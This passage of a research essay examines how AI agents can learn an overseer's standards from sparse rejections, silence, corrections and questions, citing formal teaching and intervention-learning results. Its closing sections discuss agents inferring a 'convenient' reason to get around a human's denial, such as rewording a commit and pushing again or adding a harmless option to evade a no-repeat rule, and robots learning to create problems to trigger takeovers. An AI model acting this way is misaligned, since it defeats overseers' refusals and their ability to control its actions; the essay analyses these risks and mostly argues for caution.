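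Researchers could test whether weight training can recover an unstated reason by pairing the same rejected outputs with preferred outputs chosen for different reasons, training a model on each set, and comparing the models on new cases where those reasons call for different outputs. Higher benchmark scores and fewer complaints wouldn't show that a model has inferred the reason, since it can achieve both by learning which outputs to avoid.

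## Learning when corrections are rare

Developers who train a model on rejected outputs can collect tens of thousands of rejections from many users. An agent that works for one overseer may get only a few a month, because no one checks most of its work. In principle, a few rejections can be enough to learn from, but only if they are informative.

### How few examples can settle a standard

Suppose the email overseer requires only that a colleague has read each draft, and wants to teach the agent this with as few examples as possible. Two examples are enough. The overseer first accepts a chatty email that quotes a price to a new customer and that a colleague has read. This shows that the other three features don't matter. The overseer then rejects an email that has those three features but that nobody has read. Only one of the 16 candidates fits both verdicts. Two examples would still be enough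 if emails had a thousand features, because a single acceptance can rule out all the irrelevant ones. A standard with *k* required features takes at most *k* + 1 examples.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this idea into a measure called the teaching dimension:

TD(*C*) = the maximum, over all candidates *c* in *C*, of the smallest number of examples that fit *c* and no other candidate in *C*

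Here *C* is the hypothesis space. The teacher picks the best examples for each candidate, and the teaching dimension is the number needed for the hardest candidate. In the email example it is four, because an overseer who requires all four features has to reject four emails, each lacking a different feature. The examples must work for any learner that drops the candidates the examples contradict. This prevents the teacher and learner from using a private code, such as agreeing that any email to a certain customer means "a colleague must read it".

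Some simple standards take many examples to teach. Suppose an overseer objects to the agent emailing either exactly one of 100 customers or none of them. A single rejection teaches the agent which customer to avoid. But to teach it that there is no such customer, the overseer has to accept an email to every one of them, since each acceptance rules out only one customer. Goldman and Kearns use a class of this kind to show the worst case for teaching. It takes one example fewer than the number of possible standards (here, 100 examples for 101 standards), and no class of the same size needs more. An agent that learns a prohibition from one correction may therefore still take a very long time to learn that there are no others.

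The agent doesn't always need that certainty. If it only has to be right about most customers, it needs far fewer examples, because this class has a Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of only one.

### The nearest acceptable version

An overseer who corrects a rejected draft gives the agent a second example along with the verdict. Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, study how much this helps. In their main model, the learner submits an example and receives its verdict and the closest example with the opposite verdict. For emails, the closest example is the one that differs in the fewest features.

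Suppose the overseer requires that a colleague read the draft and that it contain no price, and the agent submits a draft that lacks all four features. A bare rejection would rule out only one of the 16 candidates, the fewest for any draft. Instead, the overseer has a colleague read the draft, removes the price and sends it, still chatty and still to a new customer. The rejection of the original and the approval of the repaired version leave three candidates: the reading, the absence of a price, or both. If the agent also knows that the overseer changes only what is necessary, it can conclude that both are required, because an overseer who cared about only one would have made only that change. When the overseer repairs drafts this way, a draft that lacks all four features is the most informative one to submit.

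The table shows how many email drafts the agent must submit in the worst case to identify the standard, based on the results of Mansouri and colleagues.

| Overseer's standard | Verdicts only | Verdicts and nearest opposite example |
|---|---|---|
| Some set of required features, out of ten | 10 | 1 |
| A maximum length of up to 1,000 words | About 10 | 1 |
| A list of rules in which some override others, with ten features | At least 255 | At least 255 |

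When the reason for a rejection is a length limit, the overseer trims the long draft to exactly the permitted length, which reveals the limit. Without the trimmed version, the agent has to find the limit by repeatedly halving the range of possible limits.

The last row shows where contrast fails. Suppose the overseer has a complicated list of objections but accepts anything the manager has signed off on. The nearest acceptable version of every rejected draft is then the same draft with the manager's signature, so the agent keeps learning about the signature and learns nothing about the objections. Something similar happens when an overseer always fixes problems by rewriting the email personally, or by adding "subject to confirmation" to any sentence they dislike.

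A repair still helps when it isn't the closest acceptable version. If the overseer returns any acceptable version within a limit the agent sets on the number of changes, four drafts are enough to find which of ten features are required. But all these results assume the learner knows how its contrasting examples are chosen. Mansouri and colleagues consider this assumption realistic when the examples come from a program, but often too strong otherwise. Overseers also make incidental changes, and an agent that expects only necessary changes will treat them as requirements.

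### Learners that misjudge the evidence

With so few examples, misreading one does more damage. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) studies learners that sometimes misjudge whether an example fits a candidate, as when someone takes 27 for a prime number. A learner that drops every candidate that seems not to fit can permanently lose the right one after one mistake. The paper's "prudent" learner keeps all the candidates and picks the one that seems to fit the most examples.

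Their illustration has two candidates and two examples, either of which would be enough for a learner that made no mistakes. The learner here misjudges each candidate 10% of the time on the easier example and 20% of the time on the harder one. It has to judge both candidates correctly, so it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 using only the easier example and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 using only the harder one. With both examples, the prudent learner succeeds with probability 0.89. By the same arithmetic, a learner that drops candidates would end up with only the right one about 71% of the time, which is worse than with the easier example alone, because the second example gives it another chance to drop the right candidate.

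Telle and colleagues also tested GPT-5-nano, a small model, with its reasoning set to a minimum. The model had to say which of five numbers, such as 7 or 13, divides a given example. Its error rate was below 10% on examples where it rarely made divisibility mistakes, but often above 50% on others. The task required little beyond division, and stronger models do it almost perfectly, so the result mainly shows that the choice of example matters. An overseer with time for only two corrections should probably use them on clear cases, and an agent should recheck a candidate reason against the record before abandoning it.

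### What silence is worth

When oversight is sparse, most of an agent's outputs get no reaction. Suppose an agent has sent a customer a quote and heard nothing from its overseer, who reviews 10% of outputs and catches 80% of the faults in those. If such quotes are unacceptable, there was an 8% chance that the overseer would object to this one. If they are acceptable, the overseer would not have objected, leaving aside accidental rejections. The silence therefore multiplies the odds that such quotes are unacceptable by 0.92. If the agent initially put the probability that they are unacceptable at 50%, it should now put it at about 48%.

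After *n* quotes without an objection, the factor is 0.92ⁿ. After twenty, it is about 0.19, and the agent's probability falls to 16%. A single quote that the agent knows has passed review gives a factor of 0.2, so it is about as much evidence as twenty quotes that may never have been opened. If the agent can see which drafts the overseer opened, it should count those separately.

This calculation treats each review as an independent chance to catch the fault, which is often wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the overseer can't recognize this kind of fault, and an 80% chance that they catch it whenever they look. A single review is as reliable as before, but after twenty outputs without a correction the factor is 0.30 instead of 0.19. After a hundred it is still 0.20, while the simpler calculation gives 0.0002. An agent that takes a hundred outputs without a correction as near-certain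 approval may be mistaking the overseer's inability to recognize the fault for approval.

### A car that learned from being left alone

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, had a robot learn from silence under better conditions. A person watched a model car, a tenth of normal size, drive around a building and took over when it was about to do something bad. Earlier methods learned only from the driving the person did after taking over. Spencer and colleagues also used the rest of the drive, by having the car learn a cost *Q* for each action in each situation under these constraints:

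- While the person lets the car drive, its actions are good enough, so their cost is at most a threshold *B*.
- In roughly the last three metres before the person takes over, the car's actions are bad, so their cost is above *B*.
- While the person is driving, the person's action costs less than any alternative.

The car only has to stay where the person feels no need to intervene, and it doesn't need to know whether the person would have driven the same way. Spencer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a learner can do this nearly as well as possible using only the times of the interventions, even if the person only presses a stop button.

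On a sharp right turn, a real car that learned from silence (the periods when the human didn't intervene) needed 311 steps of human driving before it consistently avoided collisions. A rival method that ignored silence needed only 223, but its car weaved. Its jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the car that used silence and 0.0114 for a human driver. The rival method's only examples came from moments when someone was swerving away from a wall. An email agent that learns only from corrected drafts has the same problem, since it sees its overseer's writing only when something has gone wrong.

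The person watching the car saw everything it did, so not intervening was some evidence that its driving was acceptable. In simulation, an expert who intervened too rarely left the car with too little to learn from, and inconsistent experts limited how well it could drive. Robot studies also tend to have far more interventions than office work. In the user study in *MILE* (2025), which models when people intervene, participants intervened about 30–40% of the time, whereas Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts.

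### Which faults people correct

Even an attentive overseer doesn't object at the moment a fault occurs. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and used a separately trained model to estimate how good each of the robot's actions was. The moments just before an intervention stood out because the robot had made no progress for a while or had gone backwards. Its actions at those moments were hardly worse than its other actions.

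An agent that attributes a correction to its last step will often be wrong, and steps that nobody interrupted may also have been bad. For example, a user who stops a coding agent after its fifth attempt to fix a test may not object to that attempt in particular. Spencer and colleagues marked a fixed stretch before each takeover as bad, which partly accounts for this, but the problem may have started before that stretch.

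The corrections in this study were also poor models to copy. They were worse than the same people's full demonstrations, and the researchers estimated that the robot's final behavior was usually better than what people had done when they took over. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a hint about what to try. Their method rewards the robot for the corrective action but does not extend that reward to the actions before it, because the robot could otherwise learn to create problems so that a person would take over.

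Corrections also cluster around the hard parts of a task. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) relies on the observation that people tend to step in when a robot has difficulty with a narrow part of the task, such as lining up an object, and hand back control once the robot is past it. These corrections help identify the hard parts but provide little information about how people would like the easy parts done.

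For an office agent, the larger problem is probably that some mistakes are harder to notice than others. Suppose the agent misspells names and gives wrong discounts equally often. The overseer reviews a tenth of its emails and notices 90% of the misspelled names in them but only 10% of the wrong discounts, because checking a discount means opening another file. Out of 100 mistakes of each kind, the overseer will correct about nine names and one discount. An agent that sets its priorities by the number of corrections will focus on names, although a wrong discount may cost far more.

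Dividing each count by the chance of a correction removes the bias, since 9 / 0.09 and 1 / 0.01 both equal 100. But the agent would have to know those chances, and it can't learn them from its record of corrections. The overseer could estimate them by thoroughly checking a few randomly chosen emails, including the discounts. The agent might learn more from a dozen such checks than from a much larger number of ordinary glances.

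The effort of making corrections distorts the record in a similar way. Overseers let small faults pass because correcting them takes longer than tolerating them, so leaving a clumsy sentence uncorrected shows at most that they found it good enough. Conversely, someone who has to approve each suggestion may reject actions they would have been happy to see done. In the two studies behind *LEADOR* (2021), a method for designing social robots, experts were still rejecting many of the robot's suggestions at the end of training, but they rated its behavior well when it then acted on its own.

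### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent can avoid much of this guesswork by asking. If it gives its leading reason a probability *p*, a wrong guess costs *L*, and a question costs *c*, asking pays when

(1 − *p*) · *L* > *c*

This assumes the overseer's answer is reliable. In the earlier email calculation, the most likely reason had a probability of 0.74, so asking is worthwhile if a wrong guess would be more than about 3.9 times as bad as the interruption.

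When oversight is sparse, a wrong guess does more harm than it seems to, because nobody may notice it for some time. If the overseer has an 8% chance of challenging each faulty email, an agent that follows the wrong rule will send an average of 12.5 faulty emails by the first objection. If every email repeats the fault, asking is worthwhile when one faulty email does more than about a third as much harm as an interruption. An overseer who rarely checks the agent's work should therefore expect more questions after each rejection, even though such overseers probably want fewer.

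Coding agents seem to ask too rarely. In the recorded sessions described at the beginning, they stopped to ask in about 3% of turns, while users pushed back after nearly half of all prompts. Some of that pushback concerned plain errors that no question would have prevented. Cursor's Composer had the opposite problem when it learned to ask instead of making risky edits. Its training penalized bad edits but not questions. Under the inequality, an agent with *c* = 0 should ask whenever it is less than certain, so developers who penalize wrong guesses have to penalize questions too.

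### What people say when they give feedback

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, looked at what people say when nobody tells them how to give feedback. In their game, one player had a few seconds to collect colored shapes without knowing what they were worth. The other player knew the values and could send any message afterwards. A program sorted the messages from 104 pairs of players into three kinds, which could occur together:

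| Kind of feedback | Example | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Not a good move" | 63% |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | 34% |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | 6% |

The most common kind of correction was also the closest to a bare "no". Imperatives may be more common in office work than in this game, where the best route was hard to describe in words.

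The best of the three learning programs reached 58% of the maximum score when it learned only from descriptive messages, compared with 50% from evaluative ones and 32% from imperatives. Yet teachers moved from descriptions to evaluations as their learners improved. An agent that is doing well can therefore expect its overseer to comment less often and less informatively, and may have to ask for explanations it used to get unprompted.

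How the agent words the question can also affect what it learns. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compare instructions, which name an action, with descriptions, which give the value of a feature. An expert taking a beginner to pick mushrooms might say "take the spotted red one" or "blue ones are bad". In their model, the speaker chooses words according to how many decisions *H* the listener will make before hearing from the speaker again:

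usefulness = (1/*H*) · (value for the present decision) + (1 − 1/*H*) · (average value for future decisions)

With *H* = 1, only the present decision counts, and an instruction works best. As *H* grows, descriptions work better because the listener can apply them to mushrooms the speaker never saw. An agent whose overseer checks one email in ten has a large *H*, so it should ask "What should I avoid in emails like this?" rather than "What should I change here?"

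The overseer may still answer with only the present case in mind. "Push it to staging" could be a policy or the quickest way to deal with today's problem. An agent that misjudges how far ahead the speaker was thinking (*H*) will draw the wrong conclusion, so this model's listener infers *H* together with the speaker's preferences. An office agent can ask whether the answer also applies next time.

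### How far to trust a stated reason

People can be wrong about their own reasons without lying. In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality and never mentioned its position. Later, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had turned down. People missed most of the swaps and readily explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to details that only the face they had rejected had.

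Both experiments asked people to make trivial choices between similar things, with little to go on. An overseer who rejects a push because of a release freeze almost certainly knows why. The risk is greater for matters of taste, such as a draft that "doesn't sound right", and greater still when the agent asks days later, because the overseer may then be inferring a reason much as the agent would.

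Unreliable answers make questions less valuable. If the stated reason is right with probability *r* and the agent follows it, asking pays only when

*L* > *c* / (*r* − *p*)

With *p* at 0.74, answers that are right 90% of the time raise the threshold from 3.9 interruptions to 6.4, and answers that are right 80% of the time raise it to about 18. If *r* is no higher than *p*, the agent would do at least as well with its own guess. It can get more out of a doubtful answer by combining it with the other evidence than by just following it. A stated reason can also be useful even if it didn't cause the rejection. If the overseer says that drafts should be shorter and stands by it, the agent has learned a standard it should follow from then on.

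### Obedience when the reason is unclear

When the overseer is away, the agent may have to act before it knows why its output was rejected. It can act on its best guess about the reason, or it can choose an action that would be acceptable under every plausible reason.

In the email example, the possible reasons for the rejection were that a colleague hadn't read the draft (probability 0.74), that it wasn't formal enough (0.24), or something else (0.02). If the agent acts only on the most likely reason, it has a colleague read the next email but leaves the tone chatty, with a 26% chance of getting it wrong. Making the email formal as well reduces that chance to 2%. Asking the overseer would then be worthwhile only if a mistake were at least about 48 times as bad as the interruption, so easy precautions can replace many questions. The agent can't cover both reasons when they conflict, for example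 if the overseer may have found the draft either too formal or not formal enough.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give the main formal argument for acting on inferred preferences. A person who knows what they want gives a robot orders but sometimes gives the wrong one. One robot carries out every order. Another uses the orders to estimate what the person wants and does whatever is best according to that estimate. Their measure is the autonomy advantage:

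Δ = expected value of (the robot's action) − expected value of (the action ordered)

An obedient robot always has Δ = 0. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best use of the evidence never has a negative Δ. Its Δ is positive unless it would have followed every order anyway, which happens only if the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the more slowly it learns. The result fits common sense in cases such as a child accidentally switching a self-driving car to manual control.

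The proof also assumes that the robot's model is correct. Suppose an agent believes that its overseer cares only about length and always prefers either longer drafts or shorter ones. It offers a short, a medium and a long draft, and the overseer picks the medium one. Neither preference would make the medium draft the best choice, so the agent concludes that the overseer made a mistake and sends one of the others. But the overseer picked the medium draft because it covered the delivery date, which the agent hadn't considered. Milli and colleagues find that robots with missing features obey less than they should and can do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots that consider extra, irrelevant features obey more and still do better than blindly obedient ones.

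They also use this failure as a warning sign. A robot that starts with no prior opinion and adopts whatever preferences best explain the orders so far should nearly always follow the first order. If it finds no preference that would justify that order, it is probably missing a feature and should obey. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but that in the meantime developers should make sure imperfect models err on the side of obedience.

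Their robot receives orders to do something. The case for obedience is usually stronger when an agent receives a refusal, because not pushing today causes a delay, whereas an unwanted push may be hard to undo. An agent that doesn't know about the release freeze is also the kind that would mistake the denial for a slip.

### The convenient reason

An agent that acts on inferred reasons may infer the one that lets it carry on. If a human denies a push, for example, the agent can rewrite the commit message and push again within a minute if it infers that the message was unclear, but it has to wait until Monday if it infers that a colleague must review the change. If both reasons explain the denial equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. An agent whose training rewarded finished tasks may already have favored the first reason, and it would still favor it after the denial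 without any step of its reasoning looking dishonest. The formal results of Milli and colleagues also allow for this, since they show that a robot with an unfortunate prior can refuse even a first order that may well have been right.

Defenders of inference can reply that even an obedient agent has to decide what counts as obeying. The Claude Code instruction forbids repeating the exact same call, so an agent could comply by adding a harmless option to the command. To see that this violates the point of the refusal, the agent has to think about the reason for it. Defenders can also point to the child in the self-driving car, because some refusals really are accidents.

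Those who favor obedience can accept this and limit what the agent does with its inferences. The agent may act on a guess that makes it more careful, such as by holding back other pushes, but it needs the overseer's confirmation before acting on a guess that would let it do what the overseer has just refused. This keeps it from using a convenient guess to get around the refusal.

Under the one-way rule, refusals last too long. The freeze ends on Friday, but the agent is still holding back a week later. Under sparse oversight this may go on for months, since nobody reviews the emails an agent didn't send. A single question would usually end it, and by the earlier calculation a question that settles many future cases is worth asking. The one-way rule therefore seems the better default, provided the agent keeps a list of what it is holding back and brings it up when the overseer next has time.

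Developers could also make convenient reasons less likely by having a separate model call infer the reason from the rejected output and the overseer's past verdicts, without access to the agent's planned next step. Nobody seems to have tested this on rejections, although separating decisions from writing did help models apply preferences more accurately.

Cases are hardest when waiting does harm. If the refused push would have closed a security hole that attackers are already using, honoring the refusal could do more harm than ignoring it. The overseer may have refused without knowing about the attack, or because they knew the fix would take the whole site down. The agent can't tell which, so it should interrupt the overseer immediately, explain what is at stake, and leave the push to them.
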